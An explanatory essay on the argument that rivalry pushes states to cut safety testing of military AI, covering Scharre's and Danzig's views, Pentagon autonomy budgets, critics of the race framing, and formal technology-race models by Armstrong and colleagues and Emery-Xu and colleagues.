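# The race-to-the-bottom argument about safety in military AI

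## What the argument says

The race-to-the-bottom argument about military AI is the claim that rivalry between states pushes their armed forces to give up testing and reliability for speed and capability. Each state puts less effort into safety because the other may do the same, until both are less safe than either wanted. Military AI here includes software that sorts satellite images or suggests plans to a commander, as well as drones and vehicles that steer themselves and sometimes pick their own targets. Most of the worry concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from large numbers of examples rather than from an engineer's instructions.

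Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the reasoning for companies that compete to release AI products. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies it to armed forces while denying that an AI arms race exists, an arms race being abnormally fast, mutually driven growth in the military spending or forces of rival states. The argument can do without one. It runs as follows:

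1. Safety work costs time or capability.
2. Being first, or ahead, is valuable.
3. A rival may cut its own safety work.
4. No authority above the states can enforce restraint.
5. So each side cuts.

### The terms

Safety is the chance that a system, once used, causes no serious unintended harm. A robot truck that delivers ammunition to the front on time but runs over a soldier asleep beside the track has failed in safety. The US military standard, MIL-STD-882E, is stricter. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the standard's definition of safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. No weapon could meet that definition, since weapons are meant to cause some of those things, so in practice the dispute is about degrees of safety. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled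 Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, hold that nobody can show a system to be entirely free of risk, so the test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended task under stated conditions. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. On data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time. A single reliability figure for that program would be worthless without the sensor and angle. Adams makes the general point in *Reliability*, a NASA note, which says that a reliability statement is complete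 only when it gives a probability, a function, a period of time and a set of conditions.

Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do what its owners intend, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk. The Air Force program's confidence ratings put its accuracy at 90 percent, but the trial with the second sensor showed that it was wrong three times out of four. An officer who relied on the ratings would have had confidence in the system without grounds for it. An untested system may be safe, but nobody has grounds to say so before it is tested. When a military cuts testing, it loses assurance immediately, and it may learn only years later whether its systems also became less safe.

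TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the work that produces assurance. In NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on the subject, evaluation is the broad term and testing is one method of it, with a fixed and repeatable procedure. Verification is the check that a system meets its specification; validation is the check that it suits its intended use. Suppose an army orders a drone that can recognise a tank in daylight at two kilometres. Verification establishes that the drone can do this. Validation may still fail, because the unit that receives the drone fights mostly at night. (The vocabulary is unsettled. With NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the agency invited comments on these very definitions until October 6, 2026.)

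A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less secure. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its usual wording in 1978. For example, a state that wants only to deter a landing might automate its coastal missile batteries so that they can fire within seconds of a warning. The captains of a neighbour's ships passing within range would then have seconds instead of minutes to clear up a misunderstanding, so the neighbour might automate its own batteries. Each side now has reason to fear the other's weapons, and the race to the bottom gives it a reason to fear its own as well.

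### How firm the premises are

Premise 1 looks obvious, and it is well supported for machine learning. NIST points out that a more complex system needs more tests to produce meaningful results, but the time and money for testing are limited. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, a small change in the input can alter them, and developers keep changing the configuration. A good result in one trial is therefore weak evidence that the system will work in the next situation. Safety measures can also reduce performance directly, as in Askell and colleagues' example of a speed limit on a self-driving car.

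The safety-performance tradeoff is an assumption that resources or time spent on safety reduce capability or speed. But a targeting program that is wrong three times out of four is useless, so tests that expose it don't sacrifice any useful capability. Scharre observes that militaries want systems they can trust on the battlefield. Kapusta and colleagues blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about testing and requirements, and argue that clear rules for assurance would get new systems to users faster. Premise 1 is probably safest as a claim about the last months of testing, when the obvious faults have been removed but the rare ones remain.

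Premise 2 is weaker than it sounds. Askell and colleagues concede that even companies may gain little or no advantage from moving first, because a latecomer can learn from the leader's research, and that a race to the bottom is less likely without that advantage. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, make a similar argument about states. They argue that military AI has no finish line and that any lead is brief, because knowledge spreads through publication, copying and theft. They admit exceptions such as stealth aircraft, where a lead has lasted for decades because it depended on industrial capacity and manufacturing skill that outsiders could not easily copy. Even a brief lead could be very valuable to a state that expects a war during it.

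Premise 3 requires only that a rival *may* cut back on safety. States keep the details of their weapons tests secret, so other states can find it hard to tell a careful rival from a careless one.

A contrast with ordinary industry helps explain premise 4. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race to the bottom. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers penalize a company for its failures, which raises the "bottom" to a tolerable level. Scharre draws a comparison with financial markets, where a regulator can force every trader to accept automatic halts when prices move too fast. Nobody can force such a halt on two rival states, so any restraint has to come from the states themselves. They can still sign treaties, and each government can bind its own armed forces.

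### A game with two states

Suppose two states, North and South, are developing the same kind of autonomous weapon. Each can be careful and finish its tests before putting the weapon into service, or it can rush. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each state, with North's number first.

| | South is careful | South rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **North is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
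| **North rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If South is careful, North gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If South rushes, North gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. North does better by one point if it rushes in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, so does South. Both therefore rush and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

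Let *p* be the probability North assigns to South being careful. North can then expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* points from being careful and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* points from rushing. Rushing is better by one point whatever the value of *p*, so North would rush even if it were certain that South would be careful.

Now let accidents cost something. A state that rushes fields a weapon with more undiscovered faults, and some of those faults will kill its own soldiers or wreck its own equipment. Subtract 2 from whoever rushes:

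| | South is careful | South rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **North is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **North rushes** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If South is careful, North gets 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing. If South rushes, North gets 1 by being careful and 0 by rushing. Being careful is now each state's best choice whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 without a treaty, an inspector or any trust. They are still rivals, because a careful North does worse when South rushes than when South is careful.

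Rushing gained one point in the first table, so the result reverses only if the expected loss from accidents is greater than 1. A one-in-ten chance of losing 20, for example, gives the expected loss of 2 in the table. The loss also has to fall on the state that rushed, and who bears the losses from a weapon's failures is an empirical question. The state's decision also depends on how large it believes the loss to be. Scharre notes that accident rates are unknown for technologies still in development, and militaries learn them through testing. A state whose true expected loss is 2 may estimate it at 0.5, skip the tests that would have corrected the estimate, and rush.

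A middle case arises when the advantage of being first is small. Suppose that in the first table, which leaves out accident costs, a state that rushes alone gets 2.5 instead of 4. Care is still worth 1 + 2*p* to North, but rushing is now worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Care is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Suspicion alone can lead both states to rush, but evidence that a rival is taking care can reverse this.

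All three versions are crude, and Askell and colleagues themselves list the faults of such games. Developers can take varying degrees of care. A developer can cut safety unintentionally by failing to foresee the effects of a small safety budget. Each side may misread what the other has done. Real rivals also meet repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate, and a single-round game therefore tends to make the prospects look worse than they are. Formal race models, such as the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, add differences in capability and hostility between the states.

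### Three claims in one

People who invoke the race to the bottom often make three claims at once: that militaries field unsafe systems, that rivalry is the reason, and that each side's cuts to safety cause the other's. But militaries could field unsafe systems for reasons other than rivalry, and rivalry could lead both sides to cut safety without either side's cuts causing the other's.

To show that a military fields unsafe systems, one needs evidence of their condition when they entered service. This means knowing which tests the program planned, which it ran, what faults they revealed, and how often the system later failed per hour or mission of use. A list of accidents is not enough, because armed forces accept some accidents, and a new system could have many and still be safer than the one it replaced. A list of skipped tests is not enough either, because it shows that there was less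 assurance of a system's safety, but the system may still be just as safe.

The claim about rivalry concerns motive, and there are other possible motives for cutting safety. The manager of the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft that crashed repeatedly during development, blamed a funding deadline for incomplete testing. Suppliers also have their own interests. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper from the AI Now Institute, accuses AI companies of using a "purported AI arms race" to justify lower safety thresholds for military use. Arbel and Tokson write that a race may put real pressure on developers, or may be "a convenient alibi" for those who wanted to spend less on safety anyway. Speeches about a rival are not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Better evidence would be records from the time of the decision, in which officials weigh a rival's progress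 against a test they then drop, or a comparison of similar programs with and without a serious competitor. Scholars of arms races already make a similar distinction. The definition that Scharre takes from the political scientist Michael Wallace counts growth in military spending only if it comes from the rivalry and "not from domestic forces".

The third claim, that each side's cuts cause the other's, is the most demanding, and the first table does not support it. In that table, North does better by rushing whatever South does. North's choice depends on what it expects of South only in the stag hunt. Establishing the third claim would require evidence that one state cut, that the other learned of the cut or suspected it, and that the other then cut for that reason, with some sign that it would have tested more if its rival had. Showing a spiral would require that evidence from both sides,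 and secrecy makes it hard to get from even one.

A state might also be wrong to suspect that its rival has cut safety. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can start one, as each state reads the other's investment as a threat. If North drops its tests because it wrongly believes that South has dropped its own, South could change North's mind by disclosing how it tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, this disclosure would not help, because North would rush anyway for the extra point.

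## Paul Scharre's case that unsafe fielding is the danger

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. He now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* he claims that there is no arms race in military AI, but that states may shorten their testing and field unsafe systems if they believe there is one. Evidence against an arms race therefore does not show that testing is safe from cuts.

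### Why he sees no arms race

Scharre argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon, so countries can compete to adopt it without arming against each other. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition to decide whether they are also in an arms race. Wallace looked for "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations" that result from their rivalry. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and heavily interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25.

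Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capability and interdependence, but he finds spending on military AI far too small for an arms race. Bloomberg Government, a news and research service, identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total of more than $700 billion. He admits such estimates are crude, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles.

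Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth, however, so AI's 0.7 percent share of the budget in one year does not by itself show whether spending crossed it. Because the threshold applies to total military spending, a rough calculation largely answers that question. If the whole budget would otherwise have grown by a normal 5 percent, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in a single year, from $5 billion to $40 billion, to bring that growth to 10 percent. The Pentagon made no such increase, so by Wallace's definition Scharre was right about AI in 2020.

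A narrower definition might give a different answer. Scharre's classic examples, the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the US-Soviet nuclear race, each centred on one class of weapon, and he gives no growth rate for military AI alone. Waddell (2019) reported for Axios that PAX, a Dutch nonprofit, saw "clear signs of the start of an AI arms race", and that seven leading countries in AI research were all developing weapons that hand more of the killing process to computers.

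### From belief in a race to untested weapons

Scharre's argument about safety starts from the state of testing, citing a 2019 RAND Corporation assessment that found the Pentagon's processes "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Armed forces are also used to accidents. More than 5,000 US service members died in non-war accidents between 2006 and 2020, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32 percent of deaths in the force. Scharre calls this business as usual, though he makes an exception for the US submarine force. Organizations can also distort their own view of a risk, which is one explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

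The last step in Scharre's argument is rivalry. He thinks militaries might manage these problems fairly well without it, but a military that wants to field AI ahead of its competitors may accept risks it would otherwise refuse, especially in wartime. This step makes his argument about a race to the bottom rather than the familiar problem of rushed weapons, and it is the step for which he has the least evidence. His main military example, the V-22 Osprey, involved a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival. His examples of competitive pressure come from companies. He suggests that it may have played a role in accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots, and writes only that militaries "could" behave in the same way.

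Scharre agrees that military bureaucracies lag behind companies in adopting information technology. They can still race, because a weapon passes through many stages between the first research and its use by a unit, and a program can rush one stage even if it is slow in most of the others. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Any fault that the flight tests revealed could already be present in aircraft on the production line. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top acquisition official, later called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice".

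The F-35 is a reply to the objection about slowness, but it is little evidence about rivalry. The program began in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Scharre does not blame a foreign competitor for the early start of production. Years of delay may even create pressure to skip a stage, because a program's managers have deadlines and budgets to defend.

### A separate worry about the speed of combat

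Scharre also fears that AI will make combat too fast for humans to control. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to machines that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. The result would be a security dilemma like that of the automated coastal batteries, and eventually neither side's commanders would be able to follow the fighting, let alone limit or stop it. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre compared this to the "flash crashes" in which trading programs make share prices plunge within minutes, and warned of a "flash war".

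This concern is about the speed of battle, whereas the race to the bottom is about how quickly systems move from the laboratory to military units. The difference matters for what states should do. A state could test a missile battery for ten years, find it excellent, and still lose control of a crisis because the battery fires before anyone can call the other side. Thorough testing might even make commanders more willing to automate. Conversely, an untested program that sorts satellite images could badly mislead its users without speeding up combat.

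Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on global risks, that a military can find that its own systems work well in testing and still not know how they will interact with the enemy's. Neither side can test this interaction in peacetime, since each would need the other's weapons.

### Danzig and "Killer Apps"

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, had supplied part of the argument in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted that the United States had good reasons to pursue technological superiority, but argued that superiority was not the same as security. A technological lead can deter attacks but not accidents, because nobody chooses to have an accident. New technology also spreads, often to states that spend less on safety, and their accidents with pathogens, computer viruses or AI can harm Americans too. Danzig therefore expected the pursuit of superiority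 to increase the risk of losing control. He also thought keeping a human "in the loop", with the final say over a weapon, offered little protection.

Danzig explained this last view in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). Commanders see the battle mostly through screens, so a person who uses a machine's data to approve its decision is not an independent check. Testing is also limited, because an enemy will try to do what the testers did not expect. His historical example was Germany in 1914, whose mobilization plans were so intricate that when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him it was impossible.

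Danzig's remedies included planning for accidents, designing systems to fail less harmfully, and working with opponents on shared controls and reporting. He also reproduced a checklist from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its questions include how long a major competitor would need to turn a new technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret developing it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence might misread the program. Danzig has since urged the Pentagon to move faster, saying in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that it needs "to get out of bed" on AI. He never opposed the pursuit of superiority, so this is less of a reversal than it looks.

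Scharre's essay "Killer Apps", in Foreign Affairs (2019), argued that the real danger for each country was that belief in a race would lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that it would fall behind. He imagined a government that builds an AI able to break into foreign networks undetected. The first state to have such a tool would gain a huge advantage, so a government that suspects its adversary of building one may cut its own tests short, even if the adversary is far from success or isn't trying.

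"Killer Apps" also contains evidence that weapons can be unsafe without any race. The computers on F-22 fighters crashed the first time the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. In 2018 government auditors found that they could break into US weapons systems with simple tools, and program managers dismissed the findings as unrealistic.

The 2021 article added the test against Wallace's definition, the answer about slow bureaucracies and a fuller account of how militaries treat risk. Scharre cites Danzig when he writes that competition may make militaries accept more risk. He advises investing in testing, telling other states something about how that testing works, and no longer claiming that there is an AI arms race. Dropping that claim could help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

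### Military AI spending since 2021

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomy its own section, worth $13.4 billion, a senior official told DefenseScoop (*Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft, so the category includes many remotely piloted drones that may contain little AI. It also leaves out AI used in offices and headquarters. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money scattered through the budget, which makes even the Pentagon's own total hard to trace.

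For fiscal 2027 the department asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics" (supplying forces under attack), according to DefenseScoop (2026). Most of the attention went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put its budget at $54.6 billion, up 240-fold from $225.9 million. Much of the increase is relabelling. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all of the department's uncrewed efforts for the first time.

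ExecutiveGov's fairer comparison puts drones and defences against drones at more than $74 billion, triple the level of fiscal 2026. The rise appears steeper when only requests are compared, at about four and a half times the 2026 figure, when the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and $3.1 billion for defences against drones.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of total |
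|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development (estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems (request) | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027 | Autonomy, drones and contested logistics (request) | $53.6 billion | 3.6% |

The rows cover different things, so the table cannot be used to calculate a growth rate for AI. It does show that autonomy, broadly defined, is no longer the negligible item Scharre described.

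Wallace's definition concerns the whole military budget, which has changed more. The fiscal 2026 request for national defence was $1.01 trillion, 13 percent above the level enacted for 2025, according to MeriTalk. The 2027 request is for $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than this year's budget. Even after inflation, that is far above Wallace's threshold. But these are only requests, and $350 billion of the 2027 total depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget measures in Congress. Without that money, the increase would be about 9 percent, just under the threshold. Most of DAWG's money is in the reconciliation part, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

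Even if Congress approves the full request, AI will not be the main reason for the growth. The request is about $440 billion larger than this year's budget, and the autonomy figure is about $40 billion larger than the one for 2026, or 9 percent of the total increase.

Wallace also requires abnormal growth on both sides, caused by rivalry. China publishes no comparable figure for military AI. As for the cause, the US Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) names China's "unprecedented military buildup" as a danger to the country, but it also lists unsecured borders, missile threats, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups.

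Scharre's denial therefore holds only in a weaker form. Nobody has shown that the United States and China are in an AI arms race as Wallace defined it, but an American request to triple spending on one class of weapons in a year looks much like the naval races Scharre uses as examples.

Scharre repeated the denial in an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours. Military AI was "clearly not an arms race", he said, because it took up about 1 percent of the US defence budget. He had earlier given the same figure to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, and added that 1 percent was not even a priority. In the 2025 interview he described an "adoption competition" instead. He said American laboratories might be 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that this hardly matters if the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier. The 2027 budget request, which came six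 months after the interview, makes his argument from small budgets harder to repeat.

If anything, the larger budgets strengthen Scharre's warning about testing, because a foreign government that once had only speeches as evidence can now cite the spending. But they weaken his advice to avoid talk of a race, since a rival can read the budget whatever officials call it.

### Does rivalry shorten testing?

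Some US officials believe in a race and treat it as a reason to accept risk. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that in military AI "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment between humans and AI. This supports the first half of Scharre's argument, that belief in a race makes risk more acceptable, but it does not show that anyone dropped or shortened a test for that reason. Scharre told TIME that accidents with weaponized AI "will happen". He called his concern about accidents a minority view among national security officials, who tend to put staying ahead of competitors first.

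Replicator, the drone program that DAWG replaced, is ambiguous evidence of a race to the bottom. The program, which the Biden administration started, struggled to meet its fielding targets and had a string of test failures, according to DroneXL (2026). The Pentagon then asked for far more money for DAWG. The failures show that the program was testing its drones. The evidence for a race to the bottom would be stronger if the military bought the drones in bulk before fixing the faults.

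Other explanations do not depend on a foreign rival. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes excessive faith in new weapons to wishful thinking, a "can-do" culture, competition between the armed services, and program managers who exaggerate to win resources. In the accidents that *Machine Failing* (2024) examines, procurement officials and contractors made software decisions that set users up to fail. Rivalry could make these habits worse, for instance if a manager cites China to protect an immature program.

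Less caution in testing can also be reasonable. CNAS (2025) recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly because the risk to life is different when nobody is on board. A crash that would have killed a V-22 crew may cost only money if the aircraft is a drone. That justifies taking more risks during a test but not skipping it, because a drone that confuses its targets can still kill people once it is in service.

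In 2025, Scharre worried that China's armed forces might take more risks because they feel behind the United States, or because Xi Jinping orders them to field a system whatever its failure rate. Only the first reason fits his theory about rivalry, since obedience to a leader could lead a country with no rivals to field the same unsafe system. Scharre added that the Chinese officers he meets are sceptical of AI and want to keep control of it.

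### Critics of the race framing

Scharre rejects the label "arms race" but accepts that states compete in military AI. Other critics object to more than the label. Pascal and Hwang attacked the framing in *Foreign Policy* (2019) after the presidential candidate Andrew Yang warned that the United States might be losing the AI arms race to China. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that profit drives AI development and that the leading companies are not building weapons. It adds that success can be measured in so many ways, from research spending to deployed military systems, that someone can pick figures to support almost any story about who is ahead.

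This is a good reason to distrust claims about a race, but it does not remove the danger Scharre describes. If nobody can measure who is ahead, officials can easily believe that they are behind, and no statistic will prove them wrong. Scharre made the related point in the 2025 interview that a government can count an enemy's aircraft but cannot tell without fighting whether the enemy's software for controlling drone swarms is better than its own.

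In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse both AI companies and organizations devoted to "AI safety" of lowering military safety thresholds. They point out that nuclear researchers developed methods of risk analysis while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and that defence systems still have to meet the thresholds set using those methods. They argue that AI developers are now replacing these methods with vaguer ones of their own, partly by appealing to speculation about human extinction.

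If Scharre's critics are right, an arms race need not lower safety standards, since one of the most dangerous in history helped create them. Scharre and his critics agree that talk of a race can do harm, and both want rigorous testing. The critics would hold military AI to existing safety thresholds, while Scharre thinks machine learning needs new testing methods. Under the critics' approach, a general-purpose AI model would have to stay out of weapons until someone could test it thoroughly enough to meet those thresholds.

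## How knowledge of a rival changes safety in race models

Scharre advises states to tell each other something about their testing, which fits a common belief that rivals behave more safely when they know more about each other. Economists and political scientists have examined this belief with mathematical models of technology races. In these models, knowledge makes some races safer and others much more dangerous, depending on what a state learns about its rival and whether it still has time to respond.

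### A race between two states

Several of these models build on one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They had in mind teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but they write that the model also fits other technology races in which arriving first brings a large advantage. It allows any number of teams. With only two, North and South again, it works as follows:

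1. Chance gives each state a capability *x* between 0 and μ, and every value is equally likely.
2. Each state chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Each state's score is *x* − *s*. The state with the higher score wins and uses the technology.
4. The technology works with a probability equal to the winner's *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

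Enmity (*e*) is how much worse a rival's safe victory is for a state than its own. A state with *e* = 0 does not care who wins. At *e* = 1, a rival's victory is as bad for the state as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A state that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 0.1, the least capable state possible can overtake the most capable one by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its safety. If μ is 10, a state with no precautions will usually still lose to a more capable rival.

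Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no racer can gain by changing its own choice alone. They suggest that real rivals might reach it through a race to the bottom, in which each lowers its safety a little because the other has done so.

### Three levels of knowledge

Suppose both states know both capabilities, and North leads by a gap Δ. If North chooses safety *s*, South can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to South. Letting North win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. South will overtake if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The highest safety that North can choose without tempting South is therefore

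*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, North's safety is 0.4. South could win only with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it, no more than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets by losing. If North chose 0.6 instead, South could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing. So North stays at 0.4 and wins, but South is so close behind that the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

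If each state knows only its own capability, it can't react to the gap, and its safety depends on *x* alone. Suppose that both follow a rule *s* = *ax*, where *a* is some fraction, so that their scores are (1 − *a*)*x*. A state that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε can now beat rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *a*) higher than before. The chance of facing one of these rivals is ε/((1 − *a*)μ). Such a rival has almost the same safety as the state itself, so beating it rather than losing to it is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*. The cost is that the state would have won anyway with probability *x*/μ, and those victories are now riskier by ε. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *eax*/(1 − *a*) = *x*, so *a* = 1/(1 + *e*) and

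*s* = min(1, *x*/(1 + *e*)).

Weak states take the largest risks here, because they expect to lose if they don't.

Finally, suppose that neither state knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Both states then choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. Trimming safety by ε raises the chance of winning by ε/μ, which is worth *es*ε/μ, and costs ε/2. Setting these equal gives

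*s* = min(1, μ/(2*e*)).

### When secrecy is safer

Before anyone knows who is ahead, the chance of disaster is an average over all the capabilities the states might have. The figures here use μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5. With no information, safety is 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, so there is no risk. With private information, the more capable state wins. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the winner's average safety is (2/3)/1.5 = 4/9, and the risk is 5/9. With public information, the gap Δ has a probability density of 2(1 − Δ). North is fully safe if the gap is 0.5 or more, so the risk is the integral of (1 − 2Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) from 0 to 0.5, which is 5/12.

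When μ = 2 and *e* = 1, safety with no information is again 2/(2 × 1) = 1. The winner's average capability doubles to 4/3, so with private information its average safety is (4/3)/2 = 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the risk is the integral of (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 from 0 to 1, which is again 5/12.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
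| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the top row and more dangerous in the bottom row. The public figure stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of *e* to μ, which is one half in both rows. The private figure falls because capability matters more when μ is larger.

The ranking can reverse even if enmity stays the same. With *e* = 0.5, private and public information are equally dangerous at μ = 5/3, where both give a risk of 27 percent. At μ = 2, the risk is 19 percent with private information and 23 percent with public. Armstrong and colleagues explain that with private information, a winner takes large risks only if its capability is low, so the loser's must be low too. With public information, the two states only have to be close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ², but the chance that they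 are close falls only as 1/μ.

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* claims that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The formulas support this only in part. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but states that already know their own capability are sometimes safer if they also learn their rival's. The body of the paper acknowledges this and suggests encouraging teams to share information when μ and enmity are low and to keep it secret when either is higher. It adds that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. A government can't choose complete ignorance, since it will have some idea of what its own laboratories can do. The practical choice is therefore between private and public information, and in the model neither is safer in every case.

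### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong's model the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, let luck play a part. Their racers are two states that want to build a major military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. A state's capability now reflects things like its wealth and military spending. If *d* is North's lead in score, North wins with probability

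1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, North wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 10 and 99 percent if it is 50. When *m* is infinite, the model becomes Armstrong's. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one.

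Luck has the largest effect on states that know they are equally capable. In Armstrong's model their gap is zero, so both drop all precautions. In the new model, a state that trims its safety by ε raises its chance of winning by *m*ε/4. The better chance of winning adds *es* × *m*ε/4 to its expected payoff, and the lower safety subtracts ε/2, so the state chooses a safety level of *s* = 2/(*em*), capped at 1. With *e* = 0.5, both states are fully safe when *m* is 4 or less. Their safety falls to 0.4 when *m* is 10 and to 0.1 when it is 40.

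Openness therefore has two opposing effects. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply to get ahead. When decisiveness is low, a small lead brings little advantage, so the danger from close races largely disappears while the benefit of discovering a large gap remains. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is safer below *m* = 6 and private information is safer above it.

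High decisiveness makes openness more dangerous than secrecy only if enmity and μ are also high enough. In the top row of the table above, decisiveness is infinite, but the risk is 42 percent with public information and 56 percent with secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the conditions on enmity and μ in their text but leave them out of the abstract. Even in their own simulation, secrecy has no lasting advantage. At infinite *m*, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49 percent with either kind of information.

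They also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. Suppose the winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. With no information and infinite decisiveness, each state then chooses

*s* = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*)]/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, safety is 1 when only the winner affects it. When both states affect it equally, safety is 0.5, so a race with no risk becomes one with a 50 percent chance of disaster. This happens because part of each state's spending on safety protects a world in which its rival has won, and at *e* = 1 that world is worth nothing to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety, whatever the states know about each other. Letting the loser affect safety is more realistic for military AI, since armed forces that finish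 second in developing a weapon usually deploy their own version too.

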